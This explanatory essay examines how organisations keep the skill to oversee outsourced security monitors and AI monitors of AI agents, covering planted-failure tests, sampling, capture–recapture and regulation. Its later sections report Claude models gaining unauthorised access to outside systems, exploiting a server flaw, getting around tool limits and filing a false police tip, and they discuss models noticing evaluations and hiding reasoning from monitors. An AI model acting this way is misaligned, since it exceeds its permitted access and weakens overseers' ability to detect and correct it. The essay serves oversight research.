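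Many trainees found the signs of the first attack, a data breach, well within the time allowed, so Hahn and colleagues made the second scenario, a ransomware attack, harder. All 25 participants took the training, so the study can't show whether they learned more than they would have from ordinary work. They were also students, so the study is better evidence about teaching recruits than about restoring veterans' skills.

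### Testing with planted failures and random samples

Airports routinely test baggage screeners with software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and records whether the screener reports them. A client can do something similar by running red-team attacks and disconnecting log feeds, as in the direct test proposed earlier.

Planted failures may keep staff attentive as well as test them. Staff who occasionally see the provider miss something have a reason to keep looking, much like the people in the 1993 flight simulation whose automation kept changing in reliability. But that experiment varied the automation's real performance and didn't use planted tests.

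Small tests give only rough results. If staff find 12 of 20 planted failures, their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. A client would notice a collapse, but would need to combine several rounds to detect a gradual decline. Staff may also learn to recognise the testers' habits, or dismiss a real intrusion as another drill. To limit the second risk, a manager outside the monitoring team needs to keep a list of the planted failures.

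The client's staff re-examine a random sample of the cases that the monitor has dismissed. They should not see the monitor's verdicts first, because seeing an AI's prompts made British breast-screening readers much worse at finding the cancers the AI had missed.

Checking everything is a poor alternative to checking a random sample. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check how an AI had graded 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Some preferred to concentrate on answers that were easy and enjoyable to grade, which is a good reason to pick the sample at random rather than let the reviewer choose it.

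Random samples are weak evidence about rare failures. If analysts check 300 randomly chosen dismissed alerts and find no attacks, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the dismissed alerts were attacks, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. If the provider dismisses 10,000 alerts a month, that still allows for nearly 100 missed attacks a month. The client can improve its chances of finding missed attacks on its most important systems by sampling more heavily from them. It should also sample the raw logs, since some attacks never raise an alert.

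### Estimating the failures nobody has found

Ecologists use a method called capture–recapture to count animals they can't see. They catch some of the fish in a lake, mark and release them, and later catch a second batch. If 90% of the second batch carry marks, the first catch probably included about 90% of all the fish.

A client can treat the monitor's list as the first catch. Suppose the monitor flags 90 failures in a year. The client's staff search without seeing the list and find 50 failures, of which 45 turn out to be on it. The estimated total is

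90 × 50 / 45 = 100.

Together the two have found 90 + 50 − 45 = 95 different failures, which leaves about five that neither has found. The monitor's estimated catch rate is 45/50, or 90%, which is its true rate in this example. The earlier calculation gave 94.7% because it left out the failures that both had missed.

Chance affects this estimate only moderately. If the true number of failures is 100 and the two searches are independent, the overlap will be between 43 and 47 about nine times in ten, which gives an estimated total between 96 and 105.

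A client that has lost most of its ability and finds only five failures gets a much less stable answer.

| Failures in the overlap | Probability | Estimated total | Failures the monitor seems to have missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 58% | 90 | 0 |
| 4 | 34% | 112.5 | 22.5 |
| 3 | 7% | 150 | 60 |
| 2 or fewer | under 1% | 225 or more | 135 or more |

The monitor has missed ten failures, but none of the possible results is close to ten. More than half the time, the client will conclude that the monitor is perfect. The client could combine ten years of results to get 50 finds, but by then the monitor would probably have changed. So the method works best for clients that still have a good deal of skill.

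It also fails, more misleadingly, if both parties tend to miss the same failures. Suppose that eight of the monitor's ten misses are break-ins that the client's staff can't recognise either. The staff find 45 failures that the monitor flagged and one that it didn't. The estimate is then 90 × 46 / 45 = 92, implying that the monitor missed two failures instead of ten. Collecting more data of the same kind won't correct this error.

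The opposite error, an estimate that is too high, occurs if the client is especially good at finding failures the monitor misses. If the client's 50 finds include all ten of the monitor's misses, the overlap is 40 and the estimate rises to 112.5. The client can reduce both errors by making separate estimates for different types of failure. If neither party ever finds a certain type, the client has to plant failures of that type to learn about it.

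### Keeping the records and spreading the knowledge

A client can keep access to its logs by storing its own copy of the raw records where the provider can't alter or delete them. It should also ask for the provider's detection rules and its reasons for dismissing alerts, because these are lost if the provider wipes its equipment at the end of the contract.

The evidence comes from cases and expert advice. Target's investigators could reconstruct the attack because the company still had the alerts, whereas Australian Clinical Labs had firewall logs for only the past hour. A client that produces 50 gigabytes of logs a day needs about nine terabytes to keep six months of them, which most organisations can afford. Privacy may be a greater difficulty than the cost of storage, since logs record what employees do. Logs also help only if someone can read them.

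Rotation means several employees take turns doing the monitoring or working alongside the provider's analysts. The argument for it is based on theory and case studies. Rotation gives newcomers the close contact with experienced people that Naur recommended, and it would have made the accounting firm less dependent on its one key user. But people who rotate too fast may never become good at monitoring, and a provider may charge for the time its analysts spend teaching.

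### The intelligent customer

British nuclear operators have to keep enough expertise to judge the work they buy. *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024), from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), guides inspectors on this requirement. An "intelligent customer" can recognise when it needs work done, specify the work and its standards, supervise it, and evaluate the result before accepting it.

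When a contractor prepares a safety case (the argument and evidence that a plant is safe), the operator needs to know whether the contractor used a suitable method and the right data, and what the analysis leaves out. The operator should also be able to lead the presentation of the case to the regulator, but it doesn't need the expertise to do all the detailed analysis itself.

Inspectors look for evidence of this ability in particular contracts by checking whether the operator can explain how it wrote the specification, why it chose the contractor and how it judged the finished work. The same approach might have exposed the unclear instructions Optus sent to Nokia before the emergency-call outage.

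The operator must also identify the posts that carry these responsibilities, show that the people in them are competent and plan for their absence. ONR expects it to assess how dependent it is on each contractor, based on how scarce the contractor's skills are, how much site knowledge the job requires and how easily the operator could find a replacement. Some contractors who work as part of the operator's own organisation can count towards its expertise, but the company that designed a new plant can't. Inspectors use the guide to decide what to look for, but the operator's legal duties come from its licence conditions. One of these requires it to maintain adequate staff and money, and to control any reorganisation that could affect safety.

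ONR points to several accidents and troubled projects in which decisions about contractors were a direct cause, including the Deepwater Horizon oil rig explosion of 2010. These cases show why the regulator wants the requirement, but not how well it works. An operator could satisfy an inspector by explaining its decisions well and still fail to notice when a monitor stops. An operator that judges a contractor's work well may also be unable to take over that work.

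### What European law requires

In the European Union, a bank that outsources its security monitoring is subject to *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554*, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025. Under Article 28, financial firms that use outside IT services remain fully responsible for meeting their legal obligations. This makes the firm answerable for a missed attack, but it doesn't show whether the firm could have noticed the attack.

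DORA's testing rules come closer to requiring a demonstration. Under *Chapter IV*, firms that the authorities select must undergo a threat-led penetration test at least every three years, unless the authorities change the interval. Such a test is a red-team attack on the firm's systems, usually without warning to its defenders. A firm may use its own testers but must hire outside ones for every third test, so at the standard interval nine years could pass between outside tests.

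These tests are planted failures on a large scale, but they don't isolate the client's own ability to notice failures. If the provider detects the attack and phones the bank, the bank learns little about what its staff would have noticed alone. The authority attests that the firm carried out the test properly, which a firm can do even if its defenders notice nothing. Firms must also submit plans for fixing the weaknesses the test reveals. A bank could learn more about what its own staff would notice by having the testers disable part of the provider's monitoring during one stage of the attack.

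Separate banking guidance covers services other than IT. The European Banking Authority (EBA) published final guidelines on 18 September 2026 to replace its 2019 outsourcing guidelines, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *EBA Publishes Updated Guidelines on Third-Party Risk Management* (2026). Under the 2025 draft, firms remained fully responsible for everything they outsourced and could not become "empty shell" institutions, according to TLT's *Overview of new proposed draft EBA guidelines*. That ban requires a bank to keep some substance of its own, but a bank could comply and still be poor at spotting failures.

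The EU's AI Act divides duties between a system's provider and its deployer, the organisation that uses it. In the European Commission's text of the Act, *Article 14* requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, detect anomalies, remain aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system and keep any automatic logs it controls for at least six months. If the provider holds the logs, this duty may do little to keep the deployer from losing access to them.

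Neither article prescribes testing whether overseers would notice a failure. *Automation bias in the AI Act* points out that a duty to make people aware of automation bias is hard to enforce, and that concentrating on providers neglects causes in design and working conditions. The privacy professionals' association IAPP gives deployers more concrete advice in *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*. It warns that an organisation chart doesn't prove oversight, and that a company should be able to name the reviewer, say what triggers an intervention and produce a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

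These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as some in critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, although public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030. The regulation also weakened a general duty on AI literacy. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient knowledge of AI, and now they must take measures to support that knowledge.

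Many AI tools in security operations centres will probably fall outside the AI Act's high-risk rules because, according to a recital of the Act, components used solely for cybersecurity don't count as safety components of critical infrastructure.

| Rule | Does the client have to demonstrate ability? | Status |
|---|---|---|
| British nuclear licensing | Yes, through explanations, records and proof of staff competence | In force; current guide dates from July 2024 |
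| DORA, responsibility for outside IT services | No, it assigns responsibility | Applies since 17 January 2025 |
| DORA, threat-led tests | Partly; selected firms must undergo a test of their defences as a whole | Applies since 17 January 2025 |
| EBA guidelines | Mainly assigned responsibility, judging by the 2025 draft | Final version published 18 September 2026 |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Overseers must be competent, but the articles prescribe no test | From December 2027 or August 2028 |

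### The case against keeping skills

Working without the monitor can harm the people it protects. Suppose a breast-screening programme examined 100,000 women and read a tenth of the mammograms without AI to keep its radiologists in practice. At the detection rates in the Swedish trial, it would find about 14 fewer cancers in that round. Some of the women whose cancers were missed would be diagnosed later so that other patients might be safer if the AI failed.

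Hospitals can avoid much of this harm. Radiologists can practise on old mammograms with known outcomes, or record their own opinion before they see the AI's. But old cases lack the pressure of real work, and reading each mammogram twice takes time that could go to other patients. Live procedures such as colonoscopy are harder to practise in this way, because watching a recording gives no practice in steering the camera.

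A small company with one part-time IT technician can't run a rotation scheme or investigate hundreds of dismissed alerts. DORA exempts the smallest financial firms from threat-led tests, according to a recital in *Chapter IV*, an online copy of the rules from the law firm Hannes Snellman. A small company can still keep copies of its logs and disconnect one feed a year to see whether the provider calls. It could also pay a second company for a few days of testing, which would cost far less than an in-house team.

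Some skills aren't worth keeping. Penttinen, one of the researchers who studied the accounting firm, writes in *Technology-induced erosion of skills* that organisations have to let obsolete skills go to benefit from automation. Problems arise when people remain accountable for work they no longer understand. Hahn and colleagues draw a related distinction from conversations with staff at a commercial SOC. Analysts forget how to use a tool once they stop using it, but that matters little if the tool has gone. Knowing how to approach an incident, which data to ask for and how to connect the evidence is useful with any tool. Staff at the SOC thought these skills also last longer, which is an observation from experience, not a measurement.

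### Deciding which skills to keep

A skill can be useful while the monitor works, by catching what it misses, and when the monitor fails, by letting the client carry on. A client can compare both benefits with the cost of practice. It should keep a skill if

q·w·h + s·L > k,

where q is the yearly chance of losing the monitor, w is the number of weeks the client would need to relearn the skill or hire someone who has it, and h is the extra harm in each of those weeks. The number of the monitor's misses that the skill would catch in a year is s, L is the cost of each miss, and k is the yearly cost of practice.

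Suppose a client expects to lose its monitor once in ten years (q = 0.1). If none of its staff could investigate login records when that happened, it would suffer $20,000 of extra harm a week for the 26 weeks it takes to train someone. Every two years, staff with this skill would also catch a problem that the monitor missed and that would have cost $8,000. The skill is therefore worth 0.1 × 26 × $20,000 + 0.5 × $8,000 = $56,000 a year. If keeping two analysts in practice costs $20,000 a year, the client should keep the skill.

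If the client could hire a competent investigator within two weeks, the value would fall to $8,000, and the client would do better to stop maintaining the skill. The decision therefore depends largely on how easily the client could replace the provider, which ONR also tells operators to consider. The client can rarely hire someone who already knows its network. General investigators are easier to find, except when a large provider fails and all its clients look for one in the same week.

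The calculation needs two corrections. The client should count harm to patients, customers and other outsiders in h and L, even if it wouldn't have to pay for that harm. Whatever the result, anyone who must approve the monitor's work also needs enough skill to reject it. If the client can't afford that much skill, it should hand the approval to someone qualified. Otherwise the person who signs has responsibility without control, which Gaube and colleagues warn about.

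The hardest quantity to estimate is s, because a client whose staff have already lost the skill will find few of the failures the monitor missed and may conclude that the skill has no value. The best time to measure s is therefore the start of the contract, when the provider has begun work and the old team is still there to search the same logs.

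## What this suggests for people overseeing AI monitors

A company that hires a security provider can compare the provider's results with those of the staff who used to do the work. AI companies that use one AI system to monitor another can rarely make this comparison, because no human team ever monitored the system on the same scale.

The evidence from outsourcing therefore applies only partly to AI monitors. Records from AI companies directly support some conclusions. Others are plausible because evidence from hospitals, security or the laboratory supports them indirectly. The rest are speculative because they depend on theory alone.

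### What the monitor reads and what reaches a person

An AI agent is an AI system that can take actions, such as running code or filling in a web form, as well as answer questions. AI companies use agents for much of their own work, and each agent leaves a transcript of its instructions, written reasoning and actions. According to *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026), AI monitors are now the main form of oversight for agents inside these companies, and developers often build the monitors from their own models.

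OpenAI uses monitors to look for misalignment, which is behaviour that departs from what the developers or users intended. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the sequence. Activation probes check the numbers a model computes internally for warning signs, a second model acts as a reviewer, an agent investigates, a further automated investigation follows, and then people respond. Suppose each of the four automated stages sees only what the previous one passed on, and passes on 95% of the real problems it receives. People would then see 81% of the real problems (0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81), and nothing would alert them to the rest.

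Much of the monitoring happens after the agent has acted. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* distinguishes this asynchronous monitoring from measures that block an action, such as sandboxes (closed environments that an agent shouldn't be able to leave). Asynchronous monitoring may stop an agent from going further, but it can't undo what the agent has already done.

People could not have read all the transcripts in the search that Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes. A first scan of about 481 million transcripts flagged 9.2 million, which the company's model Claude then reviewed. At five minutes per transcript, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need 383 years to read the flagged ones alone.

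Someone who receives an alert can often check what the agent did against the records of the server or website it used, but the agent's reasons are harder to check. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) warns that monitors that read only a model's outputs and written reasoning may catch less as models improve, because models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

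Anthropic's interpretability team has developed tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but Lindsey writes that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A person who reads one of these translations also has little to check it against, because the original consists of numbers that nobody can read unaided. A radiologist, by contrast, can look at the mammogram behind an AI's warning. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) says more broadly that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers don't yet understand their limits well.

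OpenAI also offers monitoring to customers who build agents on its models. Its guide, *Misalignment monitoring*, explains that the system reviews an agent's reasoning and actions and can stop a conversation. A flag means only that someone should review what the agent did. The system can also miss problems, so OpenAI tells customers to keep human approval for consequential actions. These customers are much like the clients of a security provider, except that their provider also built the models it monitors.

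### Gaps that went on for months

One failure at Anthropic resembles the amiodarone alert that stopped in Boston. The company uses filters to block requests that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons. From May 2025 until April 2026, these filters did not run on any traffic from the platforms where outside workers give feedback on Anthropic's models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges.

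A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging. Reviewers therefore received nothing from these platforms, just as they would have if nobody had asked for anything dangerous. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a personal blog, notes that the company had overlooked the gap for eleven months. Anyone who wanted to find the dangerous requests afterwards had to go back to the raw transcripts.

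An AI search for AI misbehaviour also left a gap. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the real internet. Anthropic found the incidents by scanning roughly 141,000 transcripts. To save time, it had relied on an AI agent to find the tests that might have had internet access, and the agent missed some.

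Anthropic discovered the omission in August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The missing transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then ran the search of 481 million transcripts, which found the same four incidents and no others as severe. This is reassuring, but a search with only a 50% chance of catching each such incident would still find all four about one time in 16.

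Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes less serious actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, reached data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool. Anthropic said the known cases had minimal impact. It briefed the White House and notified each agency involved.

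In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic took about two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

There is no evidence that lost skill contributed to that delay. Showing that it did would require evidence that Anthropic's staff once caught such actions faster. Recognising a false police tip takes no special training, so it is more likely that nobody looked at the right transcript in time. The incidents support the conclusion that a sophisticated AI company can go months without noticing a gap in its monitoring, but it is speculative to say that its staff miss such gaps because they have lost skills.

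### Where AI monitors resemble outsourced ones

Serious failures are rare in both settings. A random sample small enough for people to read would almost never include any of four incidents among 481 million transcripts, so a reviewer could check the monitor's work for years and find it nearly perfect. The circuit-board experiment suggests that people who keep finding nearly perfect work start to look without taking much in. The same plausibly happens to people who review AI monitors, although nobody has published a comparable test on them.

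AI companies also judge a monitor partly by what it reports. OpenAI has said that an earlier monitor of its coding agents flagged every conversation that employees had independently reported, as well as problems they hadn't reported. As in capture–recapture, the employees' reports serve as a second sample for estimating how much the monitor misses. If employees had reported 20 conversations and the monitor had flagged all 20, OpenAI could be 95% confident that the monitor caught more than 86% of failures like these (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). But this estimate covers only the kinds of failure that employees notice, so it would leave out failures that look like ordinary work to both the employees and the monitor.

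The same company may also build the agent and the monitor and publish the account of how well the monitor works. This gives it much the same conflict of interest as a security provider that sells both prevention and detection, since each incident it reports may damage its reputation. It also has reasons to look hard for incidents, because one that outsiders discover could do more damage. Anthropic published its four incidents voluntarily, so the conflict doesn't always prevent disclosure. The evidence supports the claim that the conflict exists, but how much it weakens detection is speculative.

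### Where the comparison breaks down

A client that can't judge its security provider can hire another expert, but that won't be an option if an AI monitor becomes better at its task than every human expert. It is plausible that people will still be able to check a monitor's alarms long after they have lost the ability to check whether it missed anything, because a problem is often easier to confirm than to find. If a monitor reports that an agent copied a password file at 2:14 am, a person with modest skill can look for the copy in the server's log. If it reports nothing wrong in ten million transcripts, there is no specific event to look up.

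The monitor may also make the same mistakes as the agent. Suppose a model wrongly concludes that a real website is part of a test and submits a form there. A monitor built from the same model reads the transcript, draws the same conclusion and lets the action pass. The second check then adds almost nothing, as in the earlier calculations. Human analysts can share blind spots too, but they rarely have identical training. Anthropic's *Risk Report* includes Claude's own review of the company's assessment of the risk from Claude. Such a review may catch errors in the argument, but it is weak evidence about anything Claude tends to overlook. Shared errors are plausible, but their frequency is unknown.

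AI systems change faster than providers' staff. Analysts leave one at a time, but a company can replace both the agent and its monitor overnight, and last month's test results may then no longer apply. A reviewer who has learned where one version goes wrong may look in the wrong places when the next arrives. However, a company can test a new monitor on every incident it has recorded before relying on it, while it could hardly ask a provider's new analyst to review them all. OpenAI tests its monitoring on recorded incidents and simulated attacks. These tests can show whether a new monitor still catches old failures, but a new agent may fail in new ways or write down less of the reasoning that the old monitor depended on.

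Another advantage AI companies have is that they can stop their agents while they repair a monitor. A hospital can't stop treating patients while it repairs a sepsis alert, and a client under attack can't pause the attack. After the incidents on real websites, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. A company that does this doesn't need staff who can take over the monitor's work, because it can give up some of the agents' work until the monitor is running again. The evidence supports this for agents that companies use internally. Stopping agents would be much harder if hospitals or banks depended on them, and a company can only respond this way if it knows that its monitor has failed.

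An AI monitor can also explain each alert to anyone who asks, at any hour, whereas a security provider may refuse to share its detection rules. An overseer might learn from a monitor that shows which log line made an action suspicious, as the programmers who asked for explanations did in Shen and Tamkin's experiment. But security staff told Thurner and colleagues that models can explain wrong answers persuasively, and a monitor can't explain a problem it hasn't detected. Whether people can learn from a monitor how to catch that monitor's mistakes is speculative.

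### Does overseeing AI weaken the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans, reasoning and actions faster than a person can follow, and keeps asking for approval. After a while the person approves without paying much attention. The person also does less of the underlying work, and so loses or never gains the knowledge needed to judge the agent.

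Their paper draws on decades of research on automation, including Bainbridge's, and on newer reports from software developers who struggle to stay engaged while supervising coding agents. It also cites an early study that found less connectivity in the brains of people who wrote essays with a language model. Much of this evidence concerns people who use AI to do a task, and the brain study did not measure whether people became worse at spotting errors. Experiments support the claim that people pay less attention when a system is reliable. The stronger claim, that overseeing AI destroys skill, is plausible, but nobody has shown it.

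Mitchell and colleagues add that inattentive oversight could affect the AI itself, because developers commonly train models on people's reactions to them. Suppose an agent proposes 100 plans, ten of them bad. An alert overseer rejects all ten, but a tired one rejects only two. If the developer treats approval as success, training then rewards eight bad plans. If those eight had confident, easily skimmed summaries, training may produce more such summaries, which would make the next overseer less careful. This could happen without anyone intending it. The effect is speculative, since it requires developers to train on approvals without checking them independently, and no one has measured its size.

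To detect the decline early, they suggest tracking whether reviewers take longer over more complex work, how often reviewers disagree with the agent, and whether they ask for more evidence when more is at stake. They acknowledge that this is a form of workplace surveillance and that reviewers may learn to satisfy the measure. The circuit-board experiment is another reason for caution, because the time people spent on each board didn't reveal their lapses in attention. The proposal to bar people from granting approvals they benefit from avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on measuring attention.

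Data on what people actually do are harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed how people use Claude Code, the company's coding agent. New users let it act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns versus 5% for new users.

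Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users supervise differently, by watching the agent and stepping in when necessary. That may be right, but interruptions could also rise even if attention stayed the same or fell, because users who have turned approvals off can no longer refuse a bad step and can only interrupt. About 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, and 17% happened because Claude was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. No one counted the errors that should have prompted an interruption but didn't.

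Inside Anthropic, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Most of the fall may have happened because the agent needed less help. But the figures are also consistent with engineers becoming slower to notice when it did need help, because they don't intervene when they miss an error.

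In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and held 53 longer interviews. Some feared they would lose the skills needed to check Claude's code as they wrote less themselves, a problem Anthropic called a "paradox of supervision". Some deliberately did tasks without AI to stay in practice. Their answers show that people close to the technology take the risk seriously, but Anthropic didn't test their skills, and people are poor judges of whether they have lost a skill.

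### The case for better monitors over preserved skill

The strongest reply to Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi is that human reviewers can read only a small share of the transcripts. Suppose a company employed 100 expert reviewers who each read 24,000 transcripts a year. They would cover 2.4 million, or 0.5% of the 481 million that Anthropic searched. If they never made a mistake, they would still find only about one in 200 failures scattered at random. An AI monitor that read everything and caught only half the failures would find 100 times as many. Even if the reviewers lost all their skill by using it, the company would catch far more failures than before.

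AI can also catch failures that people miss. OpenAI describes a method in which models read users' reactions in real conversations for signs that something has gone wrong, and can identify misbehaviour even when the users aren't aware of it. AI may similarly help people check an agent's work. A reviewer who would need a day to trace its actions across six systems could instead spend an hour judging records that another AI has collected.

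Mitchell and colleagues agree that better tools and more transparency are necessary, but object that explanations depend on the same abilities that heavy use of AI weakens. An explanation can be wrong, or can settle the reader's opinion before they look at the evidence. They also argue that no interface can make up for a reviewer's exhaustion or lack of relevant expertise, so employers have to change working conditions as well.

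The reply is convincing about finding ordinary failures. Even skilled people can't read hundreds of millions of transcripts, and the evidence supports the conclusion that AI monitors catch more than people could alone. The reply is weaker on failures of the monitor itself. Anthropic's agentic search missed a set of transcripts, and the omission came to light through preparations for an outside review. Another AI might also have found it if someone had thought to ask. But it is speculative to claim that AI checkers will expose one another's gaps so reliably that people no longer need to.

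### Which skills people still need

Gaube and colleagues describe a more demanding aim for oversight than taking over from an AI or catching its errors. In what they call synergy, people rely on the AI when it is right and intervene when it is wrong, so the two together do better than either alone. This requires people to know something the AI doesn't. If they can no longer do the monitor's task as well as the monitor does, that knowledge has to come from something other than their skill at the task.

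The gaps at Anthropic suggest where. Each would have come to light if the right person had known a fairly simple fact.

| Failure | What someone needed to know |
|---|---|
| Weapons filters off for outside workers | Which traffic the filters should cover, and that no alerts were coming from part of it |
| Transcripts missing from the search | Which tests had internet access |
| False tip to the police | That the website was real and the task didn't justify the tip |

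Someone could know these things without being better than Claude at reading transcripts, but they had to know how the company's systems fitted together, what each was for and where the monitoring stopped. University analysts used the same kind of knowledge to recognise students' harmless connections after an AI assistant had called them uncertain. This knowledge plausibly matters more than skill at the monitor's own task, though three gaps at one company are too few to prove a general rule.

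Purpose also matters because whether an agent may work around a fee to finish its task depends on what its owner is willing to allow. A monitor can apply the owner's rules, perhaps more consistently than a person would, but someone has to decide what the rules should be and notice when they produce a bad result.

Testing a monitor also takes less skill than doing its job. A person who couldn't find a hidden fault in a million lines of code can still plant one and see whether the monitor reports it, because they already know where it is. People can therefore test a monitor even when it is far better than they are. But they can plant only the failures they can imagine, and a monitor that catches all of those may still miss others. A monitored model may also recognise the test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* lists as a limitation of its own assessment that models may notice evaluations more often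 than the company believes.

Testers probably need some experience of the work to invent realistic failures, as Cohen and Levinthal's theory and the survey of hospitals both suggest. An AI company may therefore need a small group who still investigate transcripts by hand, even if it doesn't need them to find many failures. Their experience would help them design better tests and recognise an implausible result. The rest of the staff could do without that skill, as long as they knew what the systems were for and whom to call.

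### What outside assessors could check

Outsiders have the client's problem in full, because they see only what the company shows them. In October 2026, three METR researchers assessed part of Anthropic's August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They say they worked solely from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, but it removed nothing, and the researchers made only minor changes in response to its comments.

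They could therefore check whether Anthropic's conclusions followed from the evidence it presented, but not whether that evidence was complete. For example, they couldn't plant failures in the transcripts and count how many the monitor caught. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models low, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

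They also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold the examples, such as the security of its systems, but someone who read only the public report would still have overrated the monitor. This supports the comparison with outsourcing, since a client that sees only its provider's reports can make the same mistake.

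Greater access doesn't always lead to a harsher verdict. Anthropic shared a private version of its report and extensive other unpublished data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. The review covered AI's role in speeding up AI research, so it can't confirm or correct the doubts raised in October about the monitoring.

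Assessors can learn more by testing a monitor directly. Two outside researchers who spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring found gaps, including training runs that nobody was monitoring when the testing began. OpenAI now monitors every such run for its most capable models. A company is unlikely to find such a gap by making its monitor more accurate, because the monitor never receives transcripts from the unmonitored runs.

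monika_j and Hobbhahn propose that independent evaluators work inside AI companies and test specific claims about monitoring, including whether it covers every internal use of AI, whether it would detect an agent operating without authorisation, and whether the monitors themselves deserve trust. A first pilot with OpenAI is under way. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out a plan to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams, and proposes public measures of how well people oversee its agents.

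Such evaluators could correct a company's mistaken view of its monitor, much as a second security firm could correct a client's. They would also need AI to read millions of transcripts. If they used the company's own model, they might inherit its blind spots. If they used another company's model, they would need to know how well it detects failures, which they could test by planting some in the transcripts.
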